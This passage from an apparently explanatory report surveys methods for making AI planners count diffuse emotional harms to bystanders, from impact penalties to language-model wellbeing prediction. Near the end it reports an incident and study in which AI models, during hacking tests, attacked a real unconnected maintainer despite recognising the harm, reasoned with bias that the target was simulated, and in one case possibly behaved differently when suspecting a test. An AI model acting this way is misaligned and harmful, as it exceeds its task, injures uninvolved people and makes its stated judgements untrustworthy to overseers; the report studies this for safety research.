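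A stricter reply is to use grief only to compare ways of acting, never to rank whose life to save. A planner could count it when choosing how to run inquests, how quickly to release a body for burial or whether to fund bereavement counselling. But plans often rank lives indirectly. A planner that sends an ambulance to one district rather than another affects who survives, even if it has no names. Because districts differ in how many people live alone, counting grief there could favour those whose residents would leave more mourners.

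Adding the same average amount of grief to every death deals with this problem. If that average were £110,500, each homicide would count as £2,357,760, whoever died. Preventing homicides would then count for slightly more relative to preventing burglaries, and the planner would always favour saving 100 people over saving 96. However, it would ignore real differences in how many people grieve. That is acceptable when deciding whom to protect, but it would be a mistake when deciding how many counsellors to send to a town after a disaster.

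## Planning methods that give weight to other people's welfare

Once it is settled which distress should count, someone has to turn that decision into a term in the planner's objective. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this since the late 2010s. Most of their experiments use gridworlds, which are simple simulated worlds made of squares, so the results are better evidence of how each formula behaves than of how well it would work in a real city.

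### Penalties for changing the world

A designer who can't list every possible side effect can instead penalise the planner for changing things in general. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a well-known penalty of this kind, called attainable utility preservation. The planner has a set of extra goals that it isn't trying to achieve, and it pays for any action that changes how well it could achieve them:

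adjusted score = R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the planner's ordinary score for taking action a in state s, Qᵢ is the most it could then score on extra goal i, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty compares the action with doing nothing at that moment, so it doesn't penalise the planner for changes that would have happened anyway.

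Turner and colleagues chose the extra goals at random and found that as few as five could make the planner careful. Wrecking a machine makes many goals harder to achieve, so almost any selection of goals will penalise it. But when the penalty was too strong (λ above 1), the planner never finished its task, because finishing ended its ability to do anything else.

This penalty misses distress because it measures the planner's own options. An airport planner that schedules night flights can cancel them tomorrow, so each flight adds almost nothing to the penalty, however many people lie awake. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tall robot that puts something on a high shelf, where the robot can still reach it but shorter people can't.

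Penalising physical change doesn't solve the problem either. Such a penalty would barely register the false missile alert in Hawaii, which frightened people by changing what they believed, but it would count heavily against repainting a bridge, which upsets hardly anyone. A designer could add people's fear to the planner's description of the world, but a penalty on all change would then discourage the planner from relieving fear as well as causing it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, concluded that such penalties looked promising for some kinds of side effect but faced important challenges.

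### Caring coefficients

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, take a more direct approach and reward the planner for how well other people can expect to do after it has finished. At every step but the last, the planner receives its own reward, r₁, multiplied by a number α₁. At the last step it also receives a term for everyone else:

final reward = α₁ × r₁ + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

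Here s′ is the state in which the planner leaves the world. V is a value function, a rule that gives the total reward someone can expect from that state onwards. It may be uncertain who will come after the planner or what they will want, so the planner assigns a probability, P(V), to each of several possible value functions. The discount factor, γ, reduces the value of later rewards. The caring coefficients are α₁ and α₂. If α₂ is zero, the planner gives no weight to anyone else's reward, and if α₁ is zero, it gives no weight to its own task.

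The paper offers several versions of the added term:

| Version | Term added at the end, before discounting |
|---|---|
| Expected value | α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′) |
| Worst case | α₂ × the lowest V(s′) that has any chance of being right |
| No negative change | α₂ × Σ P(V) × min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state |
| Separate coefficients | Σᵢ αᵢ × the expected value for person i |
| Worst-off person | The lowest αᵢ × expected value for any person i |

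The no-negative-change version penalises the planner for leaving people worse off than at the start but gives it no credit for leaving them better off. Another version covers people who are active at the same time as the planner. It adds their expected rewards at every step, so it can count distress while a plan is under way. The other versions count only what happens after the plan ends, so they would miss a year of noise from building a new road.

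In one experiment, two agents each had to build a box in a workshop with only one key. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues gave the first agent an α₁ of 1 and varied α₂:

| α₂ | First agent's behaviour | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 |

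The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so returning it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90. The first agent loses another 8 points by waiting and saves the second agent 8, so waiting is worthwhile only if the second agent's reward counts for more than the first agent's.

Another gridworld includes something like an emotional harm. The shortest path to an exit crosses a garden, whose owner gets upset and loses 20 points whenever anyone walks through. With a coefficient of zero for the owner, the planner walks through, and with a coefficient of 1 it goes round. At 10 it spends 50 points on a fence, which also forces a third agent to take the longer path. Giving heavy weight to one person's distress can therefore make somebody else worse off.

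In a third example, several agents want to play with a doll. The expected-value version moves the doll closer to most of them, and the worst-case version moves it to shorten the longest walk. The no-negative-change version leaves it where it is because moving it would make one agent worse off.

The added term can also keep the planner from ever finishing. If the expected penalty at the last step is large, the planner can avoid it by never reaching that step. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen when every step has a negative reward, later rewards count in full and at least one policy always finishes.

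### Testing the formulas on a very small harm

Suppose a plan would save a city £1 million but lower the life satisfaction of each of its million residents by 0.001 points for a year. At £13,000 per WELLBY, each person's loss is worth £13 and the total is £13 million, so a planner that added up everyone's losses would reject the plan. The table shows the loss under each formula if every caring coefficient is 1, each resident is equally likely to supply the value function, and nothing is discounted.

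| Version | Loss recorded |
|---|---|
| Expected value | £13 |
| Worst case | £13 if the least satisfied resident is affected, otherwise nothing |
| No negative change | £13 |
| Separate coefficients | £13 million |
| Worst-off person | £13 if the least satisfied resident is affected, otherwise nothing |
| People active at the same time | £13 million |

The expected-value version records only £13 because the probabilities add up to 1, which turns the sum into an average. Raising α₂ to a million restores the full loss, but the designers have to change α₂ whenever the population changes. If they left α₂ at a million and used the planner for a region of 5 million people, it would count only a fifth of a loss that fell on everyone.

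Even with the right α₂, P(V) can describe either uncertainty about what one person wants or the mix of people in a crowd. The formula gives the same result for a one-in-a-million chance that a single resident hates a plan as for a city of a million in which one resident certainly does. With α₂ at a million, the formula would exaggerate the expected loss in the first case a millionfold. Separate coefficients avoid this by averaging over the uncertainty about each person and then summing across people.

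The worst-case and worst-off versions can ignore large losses as well as small ones. If the least satisfied resident scores 1 out of 10, a plan could take everyone else from 8 to 2 without any penalty. The worst-case version may work well for its intended purpose of avoiding rare disasters, but it can't represent a harm spread over a city. The worst-off version has another problem if a designer scores people from 0 to 10. Doubling someone's coefficient doubles their score and makes them look better off, so the planner becomes less likely to protect them. Most of the paper's examples avoid this problem because their rewards are costs, with negative values.

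The no-negative-change version can count small losses if α₂ is large enough, but it gives no credit for anyone's gains. In Boston it would have counted the disruption to families, but it would have counted the teenagers' extra sleep only because the district had made that a separate goal. A successor, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), has the planner predict an action's consequences before taking it and penalises the average of the negative changes across several value functions. If each function belonged to a different person, this average would likewise not show how many people were affected.

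### Counting what other people can still do

Klassen and colleagues avoid putting a value on anyone's welfare. Their planner describes the world as a list of facts that are true or false, such as whether a square has oil on it. A plan has a goal side effect if someone could have achieved a certain goal before the plan but can't afterwards. The planner adds up these blocked goals, giving each a weight:

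score = Σ w(goal, person) × [1 if the plan makes the goal impossible for that person, otherwise 0]

In the main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches, and animals can't cross the oil. The direct route blocks all three goals that a beaver and a raccoon might have. The truck can clean up to three squares, and a plan that uses this ability well blocks only one goal. The researchers add bookkeeping steps to the planning problem. Once the truck has reached the factory, the planner must take each possible goal in turn and either find a way for the animal to achieve it or accept a penalty. An ordinary optimising planner then finds the plan with the lowest total penalty.

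This score is a sum, so it grows with the number of people affected. But it treats each goal as either possible or impossible. If a clinic closes and its patients can still reach another one 20 miles away, the score is zero, however much they dread the journey. Klassen and colleagues suggest that a variant could count a goal as harmed when it merely becomes harder to achieve.

They also define policy side effects, which occur when someone's existing way of achieving a goal stops working, even if another way remains. This is close to what Boston's planner missed. Under the new timetable, most parents could still have got their children to school and themselves to work, but many would have had to change their arrangements. A planner that minimised policy side effects would have counted those disruptions.

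Computing time is a serious obstacle. Ordinary plans took about half a second to find, while plans that protected other agents' goals took between 14 and 97 seconds, plus up to 49 seconds of preparation. In one test, adding two irrelevant duplicates of every object except the agents raised the preparation time from about one second to 49, and a city has far more people and objects than these test problems.

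In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measure how much influence a bystander's actions have over what happens next. They trained an assistant to help one simulated person in a gridworld shared with a bystander. The bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. The 96% figure came from an assistant that inferred its user's goals and could freeze the bystander in place. In another case, the bystander started out trapped behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would not have helped the user.

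Yang and colleagues then gave the user's and the bystander's influence equal weight. The new objective increased the bystander's influence in 52% of 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced it, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. They note that there is no correct answer about whom to favour, so someone still has to choose the weights.

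Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, extend the idea to whole populations. They measure a person's power, I, in bits, using roughly the number of different goals the person could achieve. Someone who could certainly achieve any one of eight goals has three bits. The planner combines everyone's power with this formula:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The parameter ξ sets how strongly the formula protects people with little power. If ξ is 10, taking away one person's last bit of power can't be justified by any gain to as many as 1,023 others who also started with one bit. Small losses still add up. If everyone starts with one bit, a loss of 0.01 bits each is as bad as one person losing a whole bit when it affects 144 people at ξ = 1, or about 14,000 people at ξ = 10. The formula is therefore a compromise between adding up everyone's power and protecting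 only the worst off.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier paper, gave ways to calculate such a measure or approximate it through learning. But power is not the same as wellbeing. Aircraft noise that makes people miserable but leaves them able to do everything they could before has no effect on P. Bereavement affects it only because some goals, such as having dinner with a brother, become impossible.

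### Comparing people with how they would otherwise have felt

Averages can hide harm when a plan makes some people better off and others worse off. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A second treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rate is 80% with either treatment, but the first harms nobody, while the second harms 10% of patients because half of those it kills would have recovered without it.

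To capture the difference, they compare each person's outcome with what would have happened to the same person under a default action, such as no treatment:

harm = the average of max(0, wellbeing under the default − wellbeing under the plan)

The planner then maximises wellbeing minus λ times this harm. If λ is 1, each unit of harm counts twice as much as a unit of benefit. Richens and colleagues applied the method to a model of how patients respond to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and benefit by only 2%.

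The measure would suit the relatives in the assisted dying assessment, whose relief and distress could cancel out in an average, but it is hard to estimate. Suppose half of relatives rate their life satisfaction at 6 and half at 8, whether or not the patient had an assisted death. The assisted deaths may have changed nobody's rating, or they may have moved everyone who would have answered 8 down to 6 and everyone else up to 8, in which case half of the relatives lost two points. The survey results would be the same in both cases, so the average harm could be anything from zero to one point. Richens and colleagues describe how to calculate an upper limit on the harm when nobody knows enough about cause and effect to estimate it more precisely.

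Whether a plan counts as harmful also depends on the default it is compared with. Boston's new timetable harmed families who had to reorganise their mornings if the default is the old timetable, but the old timetable was already harming teenagers if the default is one that let them sleep.

### Adding up harm across a population

*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2023) measures harm against a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. A plan harms someone if it leaves them below that level when an alternative would have left them better off. In the paper's example, a waiter who can normally expect a 20% tip is harmed by a smaller one if the customer had the cash to pay more, but not by missing out on a 30% tip.

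A poorly chosen default could cause a planner to ignore diffuse harms. If the default were a life satisfaction of 7, a plan that lowered a million people's life satisfaction from 8 to 7.99 for a year would count as harmless, despite a loss of 10,000 WELLBYs. Setting the default at each person's present level avoids this but makes it easier to leave unhappy people as they are.

Beckers and colleagues doubt that a planner should simply add up everyone's expected harm. They note that people often treat very small risks as zero, and suggest weighting probabilities to reflect this. In their example, a driverless car has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident at the speed limit and half that chance at a lower speed. Most people prefer the faster car. But over 100 million journeys, the difference is 50 fatal accidents, which a planner that rounded both risks to zero would ignore. People overrate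 other small risks, such as terrorism, so the weights would also vary with how frightening a danger seems. Beckers and colleagues leave policymakers to judge how far to follow these reactions.

Another proposal is to penalise plans that concentrate harm on an identifiable group. The planner adds up the harm to everyone, then adds a fixed amount if the group's average loss exceeds the population's by more than a set margin. Suppose one flight plan lowers the life satisfaction of each of a million residents by 0.01 points for a year, a total loss of 10,000 WELLBYs, while another lowers it by one point for each of 9,000 people under a single route, a total loss of 9,000 WELLBYs. If the planner only added up the harm, it would choose the single route. With a penalty of more than 1,000 WELLBYs, it would choose to spread the harm out. However, someone must list the groups in advance, and could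 easily leave out residents under a route that doesn't exist yet.

Another compromise gives more weight to whoever has done worst so far. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks people by their total outcomes and weights them by rank. Suppose two people have 10 points and 2 points, and the planner can give one more point to either. If the lower total has a weight of 0.9 and the higher one 0.1, giving the point to the person with 2 scores 3.7, while giving it to the person with 10 scores 2.9. The best action therefore depends on what each person has already received. Before routing a new flight path over a neighbourhood, a planner that kept such a record could take into account the waste depot and night bus route already there.

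### Where information about feelings would come from

These methods need very different information, and most of the papers assume that the planner already has it.

| Method | What the planner needs to know | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility preservation | Nothing about feelings | None needed |
| Caring coefficients | How well off each person would be after each plan | Life satisfaction studies of similar changes |
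| Klassen and colleagues' planner | What people want to do and how they do it now | Surveys of daily routines |
| Heitzig and Potham's measure of power | What people could achieve, and how they pursue their goals | Records of behaviour |
| Counterfactual harm | How the same person would have felt under the default | Trials and repeated surveys, which may give only a range |
| Harm below a default level | Each person's default, and which groups need protection | Repeated surveys for present levels, public debate for the groups |

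Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest obtaining value functions by observing people, running simulations or asking a crowd, but they did not try to build a realistic set. They also warn that different people's rewards may be on very different scales. Life satisfaction at least uses the same scale for everyone, though researchers have debated its weaknesses.

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) tried to do without such data in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*. Their simulated robot learned how good or bad different situations were for itself, then imagined swapping places with a cat and used the same values to judge the cat's position. When the robot gave the cat more weight, it harmed the cat less often but took longer to learn how to survive. This worked because a collision could harm either of them, but a planner that never sleeps or loses a relative has no experience from which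 to estimate what broken sleep or grief is like.

People can also report harms once a system is in use. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe self-driving cars that swerved repeatedly while trying to find their lane, which could startle or panic the driver. A driver can complain to the manufacturer, but a frightened cyclist probably doesn't know whom to contact. Saisubramanian and colleagues also note that feedback can be biased, late and expensive to collect.

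### A price, a limit, a range or a person's decision

Even with good information, a planner can't be certain how much a harm matters. Suppose a planner can move some or all of a city's rubbish collections to the night, which is cheaper but wakes people up. The table shows the net gain at the bottom, middle and top of the Treasury's range of values for a WELLBY.

| Plan | Saving | Wellbeing lost (WELLBYs) | Net gain at £10,000 | Net gain at £13,000 | Net gain at £16,000 |
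|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All by day | £0 | 0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Some at night | £6 million | 400 | £2 million | £0.8 million | −£0.4 million |
| All at night | £10 million | 1,000 | £0 | −£3 million | −£6 million |

With a price of £13,000, the planner moves some collections to the night. If the loss is uncertain, the planner multiplies the average loss by the price. A price suits frequent decisions where people accept weighing annoyance against money and analysts know roughly how large the effect is. It is the only one of the four approaches that rewards the planner for every reduction in harm, however small. But a wrong price distorts every decision in the same direction, as in the clinic example.

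*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested language-model agents that could do one another favours, some of which would harm a team that wasn't present. A penalty for this harm reduced its rate among the risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, while the share of favours that agents granted fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. The paper also tested automatic checks that told agents what they had broken, which seemed to help them keep granting favours in safer ways. Such checks work for software because broken code fails a test, but no similar test fails when a resident is frightened.

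A hard limit rules out any plan that does more than a set amount of harm. With a limit of 500 WELLBYs, the planner again chooses to move some collections to the night. But it ignores any harm below the limit. If quieter lorries would reduce the loss from 400 WELLBYs to 100 and the saving from £6 million to £5.9 million, the planner would reject them. A limit on each person's loss doesn't prevent harms that are tiny for each person but add up across many people, so diffuse harm needs a limit on the total. When the total is uncertain, someone has to decide what probability of exceeding the limit is acceptable.

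Limits are better suited to things that a planner should never do, such as using race to decide where people live. Heitzig and Potham warn that a limit can rule out every plan, so the designers need to decide beforehand what the planner should do in that case. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe the reverse, in which the planner reduces side effects as far as it can without letting its main objective fall by more than a set amount. If the city would give up at most 10% of the best possible saving, only the plan to move everything to the night would qualify, even though it does the most harm.

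Reporting a range means calculating the best plan at many weights and showing the weights at which it changes. Here, moving all the collections is best if a WELLBY is worth less than £6,667, moving some is best between £6,667 and £15,000, and leaving them all in the day is best above that. The £15,000 threshold falls inside the Treasury's range, so officials know their choice depends on a value judgement that the evidence doesn't settle. The results for the workshop key follow the same pattern, with changes at weights of 0.011 and 1.

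The same calculation covers uncertainty about the size of the harm. If twice as many people wake up as the planner expected, the price at which the best plan changes falls from £15,000 to £7,500, and keeping the collections in the daytime becomes best at every price in the Treasury's range. Reporting a range suits large, infrequent decisions with few serious options and someone with time to read the results, but it is no use to a car that must choose a route in a second.

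Deferral means the planner stops and asks a person. It makes sense when the best plan changes within the plausible range of prices and a mistake would cost more than the person's time. Suppose the right price is £13,000, with a one-in-ten chance that it is £16,000 instead. Moving some of the collections without asking then has an expected cost of £40,000, which may be less than the cost of a consultation. If the higher price is instead £80,000, the figure some income research implies, the expected cost is £2.6 million and a consultation is easily worth holding.

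Heitzig and Potham calculate how many times a machine should seek confirmation when people sometimes give the wrong answer by accident. With a 10% error rate and only slight discounting of delay, it should ask for an order and then confirm it once, so asking more often is not always better. Confirmation catches accidental errors, but it doesn't reveal a harm that neither the planner nor the person has thought of.

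Whom the planner asks also matters. Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that balancing a task against its side effects requires feedback from users, since the balance depends on how much harm they will tolerate. But the user is often the wrong person to ask about a diffuse harm. The collections manager can say how much the city needs the money, but the residents would lose sleep, so a small panel of them could give feedback before the lorries' hours change.

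## Using language models to find and estimate missing harms

A panel of residents can help only if somebody thinks to consult them, and a language model can suggest within seconds which groups to consult. It could also estimate how much each group would lose, or take those losses into account when choosing between plans. These are separate skills, so a model may list a harm correctly, estimate its size wrongly and then give it no weight when choosing a plan.

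### Listing who is affected

*SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that decides whether a chatbot should answer a request. A language model first writes out a tree of consequences. It lists everyone the answer might affect, the actions that might harm or benefit each of them, and the effects of each action, then labels every effect by likelihood, severity and whether it would be immediate. For a question about the causes of the Rwandan genocide, the list included survivors, their families and Rwandans abroad. The model can record both passing and lasting emotional changes as effects, so the tree can include third parties' distress.

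A separate formula turns the tree into a score:

harmfulness = Σ γ × W(action) × W(likelihood) × W(severity) × W(immediacy)

The sum covers every effect on every stakeholder. Each W is a weight, γ discounts benefits and delayed effects, and benefits count as negative harm. The formula has 28 adjustable numbers, which users can set by hand or fit to a community's judgements about which requests are harmful.

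Li and colleagues fitted the weights to 250 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones. The resulting weights gave almost no importance to minor harms or unlikely effects, and counted a benefit only 7.59% as much as a harm. This suits a chatbot filter, probably because nearly every request could have some unlikely, minor bad effect, so these effects don't help separate dangerous requests from safe ones. But the weights would be a very poor fit for a planner that needs to count diffuse emotional harms, which are typically minor for each person.

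The formula also has no term for the number of people. "Residents under the flight path" is one entry whether there are 400 of them or 40,000, and splitting them into parents and pensioners could double the score. A planner would need to replace the severity label with a loss per person:

expected harm = Σ people in the group × probability × loss per person

Suppose one plan lowers life satisfaction by 0.005 points for 2 million people for a year, and another lowers it by one point for 50 people over the same period. The first loss is 10,000 WELLBYs and the second is 50. If a model labelled the first harm "minor" and the second "major", weights fitted to those labels would leave out the larger loss.

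In a separate check, 126 people recruited online broadly agreed that the entries in SafetyAnalyst's trees were plausible. That is good evidence that the model doesn't fill the trees with nonsense, but people who rate entries won't necessarily notice what is missing.

### What models find that people miss

Language models sometimes identify effects that experts have overlooked. In *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) asked two models to list possible harms of the researchers' own work, which uses AI to predict the effects of new technology. GPT-4 listed the risk that communities might lose trust in policies influenced by such tools. The researchers acknowledged that they had not considered this.

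However, a list only helps if people read it. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues observed a technology organisation where many data scientists ignored the forms meant to make them think about harm, or filled them in afterwards to satisfy clients. The researchers had a language model write short stories about how each practitioner's own system might hurt someone. In one, maintenance software learns that few people use a building's accessible lift and keeps postponing repairs, until the lift traps the one employee who depends on it.

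In a study of 29 practitioners, those who saw these stories spent ten times as long identifying harms and named five times as many new categories of harm as those who saw ordinary AI-written examples. But the system writes stories to be severe and surprising, and the one about the lift ends with public outrage and millions of dollars in fines. The method might therefore draw attention to vivid harms and away from diffuse ones, such as slightly worse sleep across a suburb, unless its designers asked for some stories about small losses to large numbers of people.

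### What the lists leave out

A model's list depends heavily on the text it draws on. Allaham and colleagues trained a small model on harms reported in 17,590 news articles, and it covered some kinds of harm that GPT-4 tended to miss. But the harms extracted from the news did not include alienation or loss of agency, which researchers have discussed at length, so the small model's lists omitted them too. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) draws on complaints about AI on Reddit, whose users tend to be young, male, American and well educated. The paper warns that its list probably under-represents harms to older people, women, people who don't speak English and marginalised communities.

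A tool's description of a product can also leave out people who don't use the product but are affected by it. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that uses a collection of 2,034 incidents to match new AI products with relevant past failures. The tool originally described each product by eight features, including its technology, setting and intended users, but none recorded who else the product might affect. After 21 people tried the tool, the team used their feedback to add 13 features, including vulnerable groups and existing safeguards.

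This omission is serious because people who don't use generative AI bear many of its most critical harms, including harm to their psychological wellbeing, according to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025). *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025) adds that most AI-based risk assessments ignore how differently the people involved may see and rank the same risks. Its method assesses a system from several stakeholders' points of view and shows where those views conflict. In Boston, such a tool might have compared the parents' view of the new school timetable with the district's.

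All of these tools assess AI products, so they may not do as well on bus timetables or clinic closures. To find out, researchers could take public decisions made after a model's training ended, give the model the documents officials had at the time, and compare the harms it lists with what people later complained about. A decision as famous as Boston's would be a poor test, because the model may have read about the protests.

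### Predicting how satisfied people are

Once a harm is on the list, a planner needs an estimate of its size. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, tested how well models predict life satisfaction, using survey answers from 64,000 people in 64 countries. They gave GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B each person's age, income, health, country and other details, and asked for a score from 0 to 10. All four models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

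On average, the models' predictions were wrong by between 1.57 and 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary regression. The regression had an advantage, since the researchers had fitted it to 80% of the survey, whereas the models had no such examples to learn from. Even so, the models made consistent mistakes about what matters to people:

| Influence on life satisfaction | In the survey | In the models' predictions |
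|---|---|---|
| Feeling free to choose | Strong | Too weak in all four models |
| Income | Strong | Too weak in all four models |
| Education | Weak once income and other factors are held fixed | Too strong in three models |
| Unemployment and poor health | Strongly negative | Even more negative |
| Country, relative to the United States | −2.1 to +1.0 points | Mostly −0.5 to +0.5 points |

A planner that relied on these predictions would probably overestimate the distress from a factory closure and underestimate the distress from a curfew.

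The errors were largest for people who rated their lives at 4 or below, and the models also did worse in poorer countries with less internet access. For three of the four models, Ethiopia had the largest errors of any country. A planner is also least likely to have other evidence about people in these groups. More capable models may well make smaller errors.

Telling a model what it has missed helps somewhat. When Pataranutaporn and colleagues told Claude that life satisfaction is typically lower in sub-Saharan Africa, its predictions for that region improved a good deal, though a gap remained. But its predictions for Latin America and elsewhere also changed, so anyone who corrects a model this way should check the answers they didn't mean to change.

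### From how people feel to what a plan would change

An average error of 1.57 points does not rule out estimating an effect as small as the 0.147 points that HM Treasury attributes to aircraft noise, because a planner needs to know how much a plan would change people's satisfaction, not how satisfied they already are. If a model rates someone a point too high both with and without the noise, the error cancels out. Random errors about individuals also shrink when the planner averages over thousands of people.

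Simulating more people doesn't cancel a model's error about how much a particular event matters. The Treasury lists the effect of unemployment as −0.46 points, not counting the lost income. If a model overestimated this effect by half, it would be wrong by 0.23 points for every person who lost a job.

The effects of new policies are even harder for models to predict. Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave four models fabricated research papers reporting, for example, that listening to unicorn voices made people more satisfied and having a dinosaur companion made them less so. They then asked the models about things the papers had not mentioned, such as keeping an ancient dragon as a pet. Three of the four models gave predictions that shifted gradually from positive to negative as the wording moved from unicorns towards dinosaurs. The researchers concluded that the models rely on similar wording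 instead of understanding. That may be a little unfair, because a person who knew nothing else about dragons might reason the same way. But the result does suggest a danger for planners, since two policies with similar names can affect people very differently.

Evidence on short-term reactions is more encouraging. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments, in which people read different messages and then answered questions. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.85. However, doubling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 predicted the size of the effects accurately. The experiments also measured answers given minutes after reading a message, which are not much like lasting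 harms such as a year of broken sleep.

A model's estimate could still be useful alongside a small survey. The earlier formula for noisy studies pulled each result towards zero, on the assumption that similar plans have no effect on average. An analyst could pull it towards the model's prediction instead:

combined estimate = (τ² × survey result + s² × model's prediction) / (τ² + s²)

Here s is still the survey's standard error, but τ is now the typical error of the model's predictions for similar plans. Suppose a survey finds a loss of 0.02 points with a standard error of 0.028, and the model predicts a loss of 0.05 with a typical error of 0.02. The combined estimate is a loss of 0.04 points, or £2.6 billion if 5 million people are affected for a year. This is six times the £430 million we got by pulling the same survey result towards zero. Such an increase is defensible only if somebody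 has measured τ by comparing the model's past predictions with real results.

### Why simulated people are too alike

Researchers can ask a model to answer as a thousand different people instead of asking it for an average. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer as respondents to a large American political survey. Its average answers were fairly close to the real ones, but its individual answers varied less from person to person than those of the real respondents. Its answers also changed with small differences in the wording of the request.

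Part of the explanation is statistical, since best guesses vary less than the answers they predict. Suppose half the people of the same age, income and health rate their lives at 5 and the other half at 9. If a model must give one number for such a person, 7 is a sensible guess, although nobody gave that answer. More generally, if life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points and people's details explain 30% of the variance, the best single guesses will have a standard deviation of only 2 × √0.3, or about 1.1 points. Ordinary regression has the same limitation.

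That doesn't explain why the models in the life satisfaction study made countries look so similar, because people's individual differences largely average out within a country. The models seem to have applied to everybody one general picture of what makes people satisfied, drawn mostly from richer countries.

A planner can miss harm when its model ignores how people differ. If a plan lowers life satisfaction by two points for a year for 5% of a city's million residents and affects no one else, the true loss is 100,000 WELLBYs, but a model that simulates the typical resident a million times will estimate no loss. The analyst could instead ask the model how many residents out of a thousand would lose nothing, half a point or two points, but would still have to check the answers against a survey. Any rule that gives priority to the worst off also needs this information about how losses are distributed.

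### Recognising a harm and acting on it

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI models can hack. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. AISI reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that the attempt did no real-world harm. The model had described the people it targeted as simulated, so researchers wanted to know whether it would have stopped if it had known they were real.

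To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, simulated the situation. They stopped the model just before the attack and edited the notes it would resume work from, adding as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. In some runs they let the model carry on, and in others they asked it about the situation.

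With about four pieces of evidence, the model usually described an attack as harmful and outside the task. Even with all 16 pieces, it attacked in every run. A section in the notes explicitly instructing it not to attack was much more effective, but the model still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models tested often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, this gap between the models' answers and actions was clear in just three models. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, may have held back partly because it suspected its conduct was being tested.

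This was serious harm to an identifiable person during a long hacking task with some safeguards switched off, so the results don't measure how models treat a slight annoyance to a whole town. But they do show that a model's answer to a question about harm is weak evidence of how it will behave. The contrast between the evidence and the instruction also matters, because designers can't forbid every plan that upsets anybody the way they can forbid an attack. For diffuse harms, they need a planner that responds to evidence about the size of the loss.

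Mythos 5 sometimes ignored the question of whether its target was real, and often answered it wrongly. For instance, it treated a file written for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Anthropic found similar biased reasoning in its study of separate incidents, along with what it called recklessness, a willingness to do harm in narrow pursuit of a task. In the earlier tests of profit goals, models likewise rated the same risks as less severe when they had a business target.

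A model that is trying to complete a task is poor at estimating the harm the task will do. It would be safer for a different model to estimate the losses without being told which plan scores highest, and for an ordinary program to apply the weights, as SafetyAnalyst's formula does. Designers could then see exactly how much each loss counted.

If a language model must make the final choice, the designers can test whether it weighs emotional harm by changing the size of the loss they give it. In the earlier rubbish-collection example, moving all collections to the night saves £10 million. If the only alternative is to keep them in the daytime, and each WELLBY is valued at £13,000, the move is worthwhile as long as residents lose fewer than 769 WELLBYs. The designers could tell the model in one run that the loss is 100 WELLBYs and in another that it is 2,000. A model that chooses the night both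 times is not weighing the loss, even if its explanation is sympathetic about residents' sleep.

### Language models in government appraisal

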